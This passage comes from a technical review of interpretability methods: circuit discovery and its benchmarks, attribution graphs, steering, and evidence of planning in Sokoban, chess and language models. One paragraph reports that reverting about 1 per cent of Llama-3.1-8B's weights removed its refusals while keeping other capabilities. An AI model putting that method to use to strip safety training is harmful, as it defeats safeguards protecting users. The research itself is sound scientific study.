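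Suppose patching A lowers the logit difference by 3, the direct route accounts for 1 and the route through B for 2. Most of A's influence then depends on B. Ordinary patching could not have distinguished this from a case in which A acts on the output directly and B merely amplifies the signal. In the Nobel example, restoring two connections is enough to bring back "Prize": the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron. If the researcher instead corrupts everything outside the circuit, the connection from the head to the neuron must stay clean as well. (A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour.)

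### Screening thousands of connections

Exact patching requires a separate run for every component or connection on every pair of prompts. GPT-2-small has about 32,000 connections by one count, and larger models have many more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient at the clean activation.

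Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this gradient-based estimate to connections between components. The estimate is poor when the output does not change linearly with the activation. Suppose the output equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, patching in the corrupted activation lowers the output by 1, but the estimated change is zero because the gradient at 2 is zero.

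EAP-IG (IG is short for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. At 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The estimate becomes −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, much closer to the true value of −1. One version of EAP-IG moves the activations step by step in this way, and another moves the model's inputs.

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), performs real patches. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each connection's signal with a corrupted one. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. The result can depend on the order of the tests, because when either of two connections is sufficient, ACDC may remove whichever it tests first and then find the other necessary.

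Once a method has proposed a circuit, researchers usually corrupt everything outside it and measure its faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means that every component is corrupted. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit −2 and the proposed circuit 3.4, then f = 5.4/6 = 0.9. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), EAP-IG circuits containing 5 per cent of the connections had a median faithfulness of 0.90, and all 69 exceeded 0.3. With plain EAP, 17 of 59 fell below 0.3, and four did no better than the empty circuit.

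A method can score high on faithfulness without finding all the components that people identified by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares several methods on GPT-2-small's name task, using one random seed. Three EAP variants recovered 60 to 67 per cent of the known heads, yet all three fully restored the behaviour in a patching test. Setting everything outside the circuits to zero instead gave faithfulness scores from 0.88 down to 0.22. How complete a circuit looks evidently depends on what replaces the rest of the model.

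### How the methods rank

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for comparing methods on the same models, tasks and prompt pairs. It uses four language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, so none directly tests planning or the choice of a goal.

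Instead of scoring one circuit, the benchmark scores a series of circuits that contain from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model. CPR is their average faithfulness, and higher is better. CMD is their average distance from a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. CPR suits a search for components that help with a task, while CMD suits an attempt to reproduce everything the model does, including its mistakes. Some of the CMD results were:

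| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Attribution patching of whole components, with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

EAP-IG performed best on average on both measures, which is surprising because it only approximates exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they could not run the exact method on enough examples, and that patching connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

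A shared task later that year received eight more methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that averaging the scores of several methods gave the best CPR, while discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples gave especially good CMD. They found no clear winner overall. In September 2026, MAttr took first place on the public leaderboard with a mean CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train it by repeatedly choosing a random circuit size and adjusting its ranking of components so that a circuit of that size preserves the behaviour.

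An average faithfulness of 5.6 is possible only if many circuits give the correct answer a much larger advantage than the full model does, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that suppress that answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has this flaw and that large circuits dominate the score. A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's circuits with those of their own method, JuntaLearner, which patches whole sets of components together and learns which sets matter. They summed 1 − CMD over 12 combinations of model and task, for a maximum score of 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr 1.0, although MAttr recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits.

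For locating control, it matters more whether removing a circuit would disable one ability and spare the rest, which neither CPR nor CMD measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on attention heads in 15 model-task combinations. In the middle column of the table, a score of 1 would mean that removing the circuit's heads did as much damage as corrupting every head. The scores give small circuits more weight than large ones.

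| Method | Damage to the target task | Damage to the target minus average damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Of the original methods, EAP-IG is the best at finding circuits that reproduce a behaviour but the worst at finding heads specific to that behaviour. In Qwen3, it kept selecting the same heads for different tasks. JuntaLearner barely improves on exact patching, but on the largest model it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching.

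Faithfulness is also an imperfect guide for choosing between two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method and found that the worse circuit scored as more faithful in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

All these methods need a list of components to test. To test features instead of heads or MLP layers, researchers first have to find them with an auxiliary network. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h, converts it into a longer list of feature activations f, and tries to rebuild h from them:

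f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (the sum of f), while the language model stays unchanged. The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to represent each activation with only a few features. This training doesn't test whether the language model uses those features.

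A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using sparse features, so it describes a step of computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this with features that read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features produces a replacement model, and an attribution graph shows how the model's features affected one another on a single prompt.

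An edge in the graph is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. If a source has an activation of 3 and the connection is 0.4, the edge is 1.2. If another source contributes −0.5 and the reconstruction error contributes 0.3, the target's total input, excluding its bias, is 1.0. The contributions add up exactly because the researchers keep the attention patterns (which determine where each head attends) and the normalisation divisors fixed at their values on that prompt. Otherwise, changing a source's activation would also change the strength of its connections.

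The graph therefore shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they attended to the positions they did. This is a serious gap for research on control, since a component could switch a model between tasks by changing what the heads attend to, and the graph would have no edge for that effect. The reconstruction error also enters the graph as an unexplained input. And because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers have to confirm its predictions by intervening in the original, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the "rabbit" features. They reported getting satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

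### What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter, but researchers usually also have a hypothesis about what those parts compute. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, then changes the variable and its counterpart in the same way. If the algorithm and the network give the same outputs after such changes, the algorithm describes how the network works, at least at that level of detail.

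Mueller and colleagues give an example from addition. The hypothesis is that a network adding 17 and 25 stores whether to carry a one. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry, so if the algorithm uses the carry value from 30 + 47 when it adds 17 and 25, it answers 32 instead of 42. The researcher then copies the supposed carry features from the network's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the network also answers 32, the hypothesis passes that trial. An answer of 77 would suggest that the features held the whole sum. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the algorithm and the network agree.

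The benchmark's second track compares ways of finding the matching features. Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to pass these trials, did best. In Llama-3.1, it separated the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question from the option's letter, with accuracies of 91 and 100 per cent at the best layers. For the carry variable, it reached only 65 per cent in Llama-3.1, and no method beat chance in Gemma-2. The models may not carry a one, or they may represent it in a way that directions cannot capture. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, even though the researchers used the hypothesis to choose the most suitable features.

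More flexible search methods score higher, but their results are weaker evidence of what the model contains. In the shared task, two non-linear methods raised the average accuracy for a city's continent in Llama-3.1 from 75 per cent to about 84. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including one that the model does not contain. The method may have learned the variable itself, as a powerful probe can memorise its answers.

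### Steering and transfer

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push behaviour one way:

h → h + c·d.

The direction d is often the average difference between activations on two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and c sets the strength of the steering. Patching inserts a value that occurred on a real prompt, but steering may produce an activation that would never occur otherwise. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily uses it for that purpose.

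Steering can also fail when a probe has found the right information. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct problems of the form (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. A direction in the residual stream clearly separated addition from subtraction, but steering with it did not make the model switch operations.

Quirke similarly tested whether an attention head's activation could carry an instruction from one prompt to another. In problems about adding and subtracting clock times, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of problem. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt reversed 82 per cent of the damage. By the usual standards, this head appeared to be part of the mechanism that selects the operation.

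Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which would normally count as a success. But it rose more, by 1.338, in a control experiment where the inserted activation came from a prompt that required the same operation as the target. The head had carried general context between prompts, not an instruction to add. None of the heads Quirke tested in three models transferred an operation cleanly, though the full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and problem type. The method did recover known task directions when the prompt left the task open, so it can detect at least some task representations. The instruction may lie in components Quirke did not test, or be spread across many components.

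### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

A patch along a direction can produce exactly the predicted behaviour even when the model does not use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows how this can happen. For example, a component might have two neurons. The first differs between prompts A and B, but no later layer reads it. The second strongly affects the output but is dormant, with an activation of 0 on both prompts. The component's activations are therefore (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B.

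Now patch B along the direction r = (0.6, 0.8), which mixes the two neurons:

h_B + ((h_A − h_B)·r) r = (−1, 0) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.28, 0.96).

The patch has carried the difference in the first neuron into the second, which rises from 0 to 0.96 and changes the output. But patching the whole component would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, and patching either neuron alone would also have no effect. The patch has created a pathway that neither prompt uses. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in the name task and in factual recall. One safeguard is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, then repeat the patch. In this example, only the second neuron remains, and patching it has no effect.

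In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They say a test based on it would reject some explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They also attribute the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. They do not dispute that a patch can work through a dormant pathway. The two groups disagree about how often this happens with a well-trained direction, and whether the proposed test can recognise it. Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method, and they describe a successful case in which earlier work on the circuit had already indicated where to look.

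### Where to look and where to edit

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues relied on the natural assumption that the best place to change a fact is where patching locates it. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, restored clean activations one at a time, and found that restoring those of MLP layers in the middle of the model was especially effective at recovering the fact. They then edited the weights of one of those layers to replace the fact with a new one.

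Hase and colleagues' *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether patching shows where to edit a fact by editing facts at many layers. The patching results did not show which layer was best for overwriting a fact. In one variant of the editing task, the patching results had some relationship to editing success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better. Editing could change facts even in layers where patching gave little sign that the model stored them.

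This does not show that the patching results were wrong. Restoring an activation tests whether the information there can recover the correct answer. An edit only has to introduce a signal strong enough to override the old answer, which it may be able to do before or after the point where the model normally retrieves the fact. Makelov and colleagues propose, more specifically, that such an edit can act through a dormant pathway, as a misleading patch does. Either way, a map of where a goal influences behaviour may be a poor guide to which weights to change.

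An alternative is to search directly for weights that produce the desired effect when changed. Arora and colleagues applied MAttr to the differences between Llama-3.1-8B and the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Returning 1 per cent of the weights to their earlier values removed the refusals and preserved the model's other capabilities about as well as methods that could alter every weight. The search identifies a small set of weights that can switch the behaviour off, but it does not explain how the model comes to refuse a request.

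## Plans inside game-playing networks

Researchers can test for planning more strictly in a game than in ordinary text. A chess puzzle has one winning line, so they know what a good plan would contain. They can also let a network play a game to the end and compare a supposed plan with the moves that followed. Researchers therefore have an exact target for a probe and know what should change when they alter the plan.

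The most thoroughly studied case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

### A network that behaves as if it plans

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to earn more reward. The training was model-free, meaning the researchers gave the networks neither a simulator for trying out moves nor a planning procedure. They chose a flexible architecture and relied on training to produce any planning.

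Their best network was DRC(3,3), short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each layer's hidden state has 32 board-shaped channels and can carry a plan from one move to the next. A layer updates each square by applying a set of weights, called a kernel, to the 3 × 3 patch around it. Information therefore spreads mainly one square at a time, although a shortcut also pools activity from the whole board. The network has only 1.29 million parameters.

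The first evidence of planning was behavioural. DRC(3,3) learned from comparatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and solved more levels when it had extra time. Researchers provide this time through "thinking steps", showing the network the same board again without carrying out its move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found that six thinking steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. Levels with long solutions gained the most. Without these steps, the network sometimes pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early and blocked the other boxes.

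A collection of learned rules of thumb might also benefit from extra computation, so these signs do not settle the matter.

### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained a DRC(3,3) network and recorded its games. They labelled every square with the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. If the player would not use a square again, they labelled it "never".

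For each square, a linear probe predicted one of five labels from only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. It did far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding the activations from the surrounding 3 × 3 patch hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

When the researchers combined the predictions for all the squares, they saw connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In some examples, a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one. These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence that it forms plans. Bush and colleagues also found that the probes' predictions became more accurate during thinking steps. Early in training, the network began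 to benefit from extra time at about the point when the probes' predictions of its plans became reliable.

To test whether the network acts on these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel to those at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route, so breaking the network did not count as a success. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

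| Layer altered | Player's route | Player's route, random directions | Box's route | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random results varied greatly across the five sets of directions, but the trained directions did much better on average at every layer.

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult levels that nobody had designed for the purpose. Their probe for box movements was still over 90 per cent accurate 50 moves ahead. They also changed the activations more precisely, with

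h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

where h is the activation vector at a square, p is the probe's direction for the desired move, and α is the score that the probe should give that move afterwards. If h = (−1, 2), p = (3, 4) and α = 30, the probe's score starts at 5. The formula adds (3, 4), giving h′ = (2, 6) and a score of exactly 30. If the score is already high enough, nothing changes.

This intervention redirected a box in 49.3 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, because the network tended to avoid pushes that would have ruined the level. The corresponding rates for the probe for the player's own movements were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent.

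Differences between the experiments could explain why those figures don't match the success rates above 90 per cent in the handmade levels. Bush and colleagues altered many squares along a route and repeated the change at every move, in levels where the alternative route also led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues altered only the current square of the player or box, which left the old plan in place elsewhere. When they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan. An intervention on one part of a distributed plan may therefore fail even if the network uses that part.

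They also found that the network sometimes gains extra computation steps by walking in a circle before it pushes anything. The plan that the probe read changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers trained a network that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced some of the circling with standing still.

### Channels that store a route

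Much of this plan can be read without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 hidden-state channels of the DRC(3,3) network from the 2024 study and classified 59 as path channels. Twenty of them each represent box pushes in one direction, 10 each represent the player's moves in one direction, and 29 combine several directions. If a "push right" channel is active at a square, the plan includes pushing a box to the right from there.

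Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and the activity then moves to a short-term channel.

Of the other 37 channels, eight represent the next move, eight mark targets and sometimes boxes or the player, and 21 are ones the researchers could not label. To compare the two groups, the researchers cleared a channel's stored value and recomputed it from the previous observation alone. The channel could still respond to the board but could no longer carry a plan from move to move. This kept its activation closer to normal than if they had set it to zero throughout.

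Clearing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also cleared a random 37 of the path channels. This cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, about four times as much as clearing the 37 other channels.

The experiment is better at locating where the plan is stored than at locating everything needed to act on it. The eight next-move channels carry every decision to the output, but the network recomputes the next move each time, so clearing their memory should do little harm. The groups are also less distinct than the totals suggest. When the researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the contents of the board and the moves that followed, the correlation was 0.48 for channels that combine directions and 0.40 for unlabelled channels, so some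 unlabelled channels may also carry parts of the plan.

A second experiment altered the channels' activations to change which action the network took. The table compares the results with those of the earlier probes.

| What the researchers altered | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that pool activity across the board | 99.7 |
| Next-move channels at the player's square | 98.9 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1 |
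| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5 |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7 |

The scores for the next-move channels are unsurprising, since these channels are almost at the output. The box-movement channels provide better evidence of planning because they represent moves much further ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the weak result for agent-movement channels to cases where the player was pushing a box, because the box's plan then determines the next step. They did not exclude those cases, so the explanation remains untested. Both kinds of channel did better than the corresponding probe, probably because the probes also put weight on channels that are only correlated with the plan.

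### How the network builds a route

Since the path channels are individual parts of the network, the researchers could examine the weights between them to see how a route forms. In a corridor of six squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, the box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 5. First, kernels that read the board activate the "push right" channel at the box and next to the target. Other kernels then extend the route by one square from each end.

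| Round | Active squares in the "push right" channel |
|---|---|
| Start | 1, 5 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Extending this simplified route from both ends completes it in two rounds, whereas extending it from the box alone would take four. In the real network, separate kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets a route turn. These kernels are weaker than the ones that continue a route in a straight line, so a route tends to turn only when something blocks it. Negative contributions at targets, at walls and next to boxes stop a route from extending too far.

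The same kernels can also undo a route. If a route hits a wall, the negative value there spreads back along it, square by square, and weakens the direction that led to the dead end. An alternative can then replace it from the last junction. The researchers tested this on one such level by forcing the negative values near the wall to be positive. The network no longer backtracked, and its planned route ran straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned square had faded beside a negative one. Making the negative value positive prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones, where negative values have other uses.

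Short-term channels for different directions compete by inhibiting each other at the same square, so the most active direction suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, a slight initial difference grew until only one route remained. Setting the kernels between the two directions to zero kept both routes active. Long-term channels don't compete like this, so the network can store a later plan without interference.

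This account also predicted how to fix a failure. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 levels, and on much larger ones its planned routes faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 made the routes last longer. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, whereas before it had failed on any larger than 15 × 15. A larger increase could make the plans chaotic.

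The mechanism also explains why the network usually takes the shorter of two routes, since short routes ordinarily join up sooner. Although training penalised every move, the network does not appear to compare the routes' lengths. When the researchers set up a hidden state in which a 13-move route and a 7-move route each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network took the longer one.

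Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The 2024 study defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. It found no representation of each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The 2025 study found competing partial routes whose activations partly serve as values, and called the process similar to search from both ends. It also called the network a mesa-optimiser, a term for a trained network that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence for the planning process is much stronger than the case for calling the network a mesa-optimiser, which depends on treating the activations as a measure of how good each route is.

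Most of the detailed evidence comes from one trained network. In four others, trained from different random starting points, an automatic method found 28 to 36 channels for box and player movements. All four had similar kernels for extending routes, and most showed clear competition between directions. On the original network, the method agreed only moderately with the hand labels (an F1 score of 73.7 per cent). The researchers still cannot explain how the network decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes makes it change its plan needlessly.

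### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in a single pass. Its 64 positions correspond to the squares of a chessboard instead of words.

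In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each side's turn as a move. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should matter when it chooses the first move.

The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. For activation patching, they altered each board slightly, choosing changes that affected Leela's move much more than the weaker version's. These choices made the experiment more likely to detect look-ahead than simple rules of thumb.

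Patching the destination square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55. In later layers, the first move's destination became the most important square.

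An attention head called L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) helps carry information between the squares of the first and third moves. Its attention pattern has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing the entry from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles. This did much more damage than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together.

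Other heads attend along the moves available to a particular type of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what it would attack from there. Blocking what the heads for the piece moved carried from the third move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. The rook heads probably also help Leela process the current board, so they are not specific to look-ahead.

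A probe could also identify where the third move would end. It was 92 per cent accurate, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the importance of head L12H12 depends heavily on the position. The head matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The reply did so in 83 per cent of Jenner and colleagues' selected puzzles but only 47 per cent of the original collection. When all three moves ended on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

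In longer puzzles, L12H12 also helps with the fifth and seventh moves, although the evidence for the seventh is weak. It matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in other lines. This resembles a double dissociation between two kinds of look-ahead, rather than between look-ahead and some other ability.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good lines of play. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if it were comparing the two. He could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

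Even when look-ahead works, Leela may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) disabled the later layers to see what move Leela would choose at each depth. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the full network did not. The third move's square and L12H12 still had the expected effects in these puzzles, so look-ahead had not failed.

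The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and the late layers increasingly favoured safer moves. Steering layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered the winning move in 71.7 per cent of them. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best setting solved 519 that Leela had missed but failed 129 that it had solved. Steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than restore moves already found. Leaving out the final layer would not help, because that layer raises Leela's estimated Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1,670 to 2,268. Someone who had located the look-ahead would still need to know what the late layers do to predict Leela's move.

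### Why these networks are unusually easy to read

The board helps researchers locate plans in both networks, because activations belong to particular squares and information about a future move tends to be at the square where the move will happen. The Sokoban network is easier still to study because it has only 96 hidden-state channels and its plans consist largely of four directions. It applies the same kernels everywhere, so a channel that represents "push right" on one square represents the same thing on the others. Researchers can also watch a route form, because it has to spread through neighbouring squares.

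Leela's activations are also laid out on a grid matching the board, but the network lacks most of these advantages. Attention can connect distant squares in one step, and each square has 768 numbers in the residual stream, with no ready label for each. Researchers have found important squares and attention heads, but they still can't describe precisely how Leela looks ahead. The difference suggests that a grid makes a plan easier to find, but that working out the algorithm also depends on the network's size and on how information moves through it.

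Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrent layers and in a network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Both games still take place on a grid, whereas a language model's positions correspond to words already in the text. A word the model has yet to write has no position, so researchers must first work out where its representation might be.

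## Plans inside language models

Researchers usually start looking for a planned word by trying to decode it from earlier activations. Hanna and Ameisen require two things for latent planning, that a representation of the word causes the model to produce it later (forward planning) and that the representation shapes the text leading up to the word (backward planning). Decoding the word establishes neither, because it doesn't test what the model would do if the representation changed.

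### What decoding can show

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) deliberately use a looser standard, counting a model as planning a paragraph if its activations contain information about that paragraph before the model writes it. They took the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to recover the second paragraph from it. In one method, they pasted the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let the copy write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to a vector that a separate program could turn back into text.

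They then measured how close each result was in meaning to the paragraph the model had actually written, with 1 as a perfect match.

| What the text came from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Pasted activations | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| The linear map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break therefore give about as much information as seeing the next five tokens. Most of that information concerns the subject. The linear map produced text in at least a related subject area 76 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent of its paragraphs shared details and some supporting facts with the original. Pasting did worse on the subject (43 per cent) but better on details (15 per cent).

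Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complex decoder might infer plans that are not present, because the start of a text is correlated with what follows. Pasting activations into a copy of the model is less open to this objection, since the pasted activations cause the new text. But the copy had only those activations to use. In the original run, the model also had access to the question and the earlier paragraphs, and it may have taken the subject from them instead.

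Even by this looser standard, the models did not appear to plan far ahead. In Gemma-2-9B, text generated from activations before the break had an average similarity of only 0.12 to the topic of the next paragraph, rising to 0.48 at the break. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of Llama's whole answer before it began, they usually recovered the general subject, but only 24 per cent of the outlines shared even minimal detail with the real one.

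### The rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence for both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions is the "rabbit" couplet from Lindsey and colleagues. Their attribution graph begins at "it", the last word of the line about the carrot. Features active there turn on features for the rhyming sound, which turn on features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features then help determine the final word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the final word changed to "habit", which meets the forward condition.

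To test the backward condition, the researchers traced the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The same "rabbit" features promoted a group of features for comparisons, which promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison and wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". Suppressing those features would not be expected to remove the comparison if the model chose its rhyme only at the last word.

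They also inserted plans that the model had not made. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote a line ending in "night". With the "green" features active, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads sensibly to the inserted word. Other lines fit less well. A poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", which reads more like an ordinary line with a forced ending. The 70 per cent figure covers only final words, so the evidence that the model adapts the rest of the line comes from individual examples.

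The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had written the other poems without planning or whether their method had missed the features. Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights are not public.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in five open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task, completing sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", requires planning only one word ahead. The dataset contains 458 such descriptions, 353 requiring "a" and 105 requiring "an".

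All five models did well when the answer was "a", the more common article, but the two smallest chose "a" every time, even when the answer was "an". Accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80 per cent. Failure to predict the noun does not seem to explain the errors. In a similar task about how many animals were left, smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

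The researchers traced the successful answers with transcoders, auxiliary networks that describe an MLP layer's computation in sparse features. At the word "is", features for "accountant" were already active. They activated other features that promote articles, and these raised the score of "an". A program then identified the planning features in every example by selecting those that were active at "is" and either promoted the planned noun or responded mainly to text containing it.

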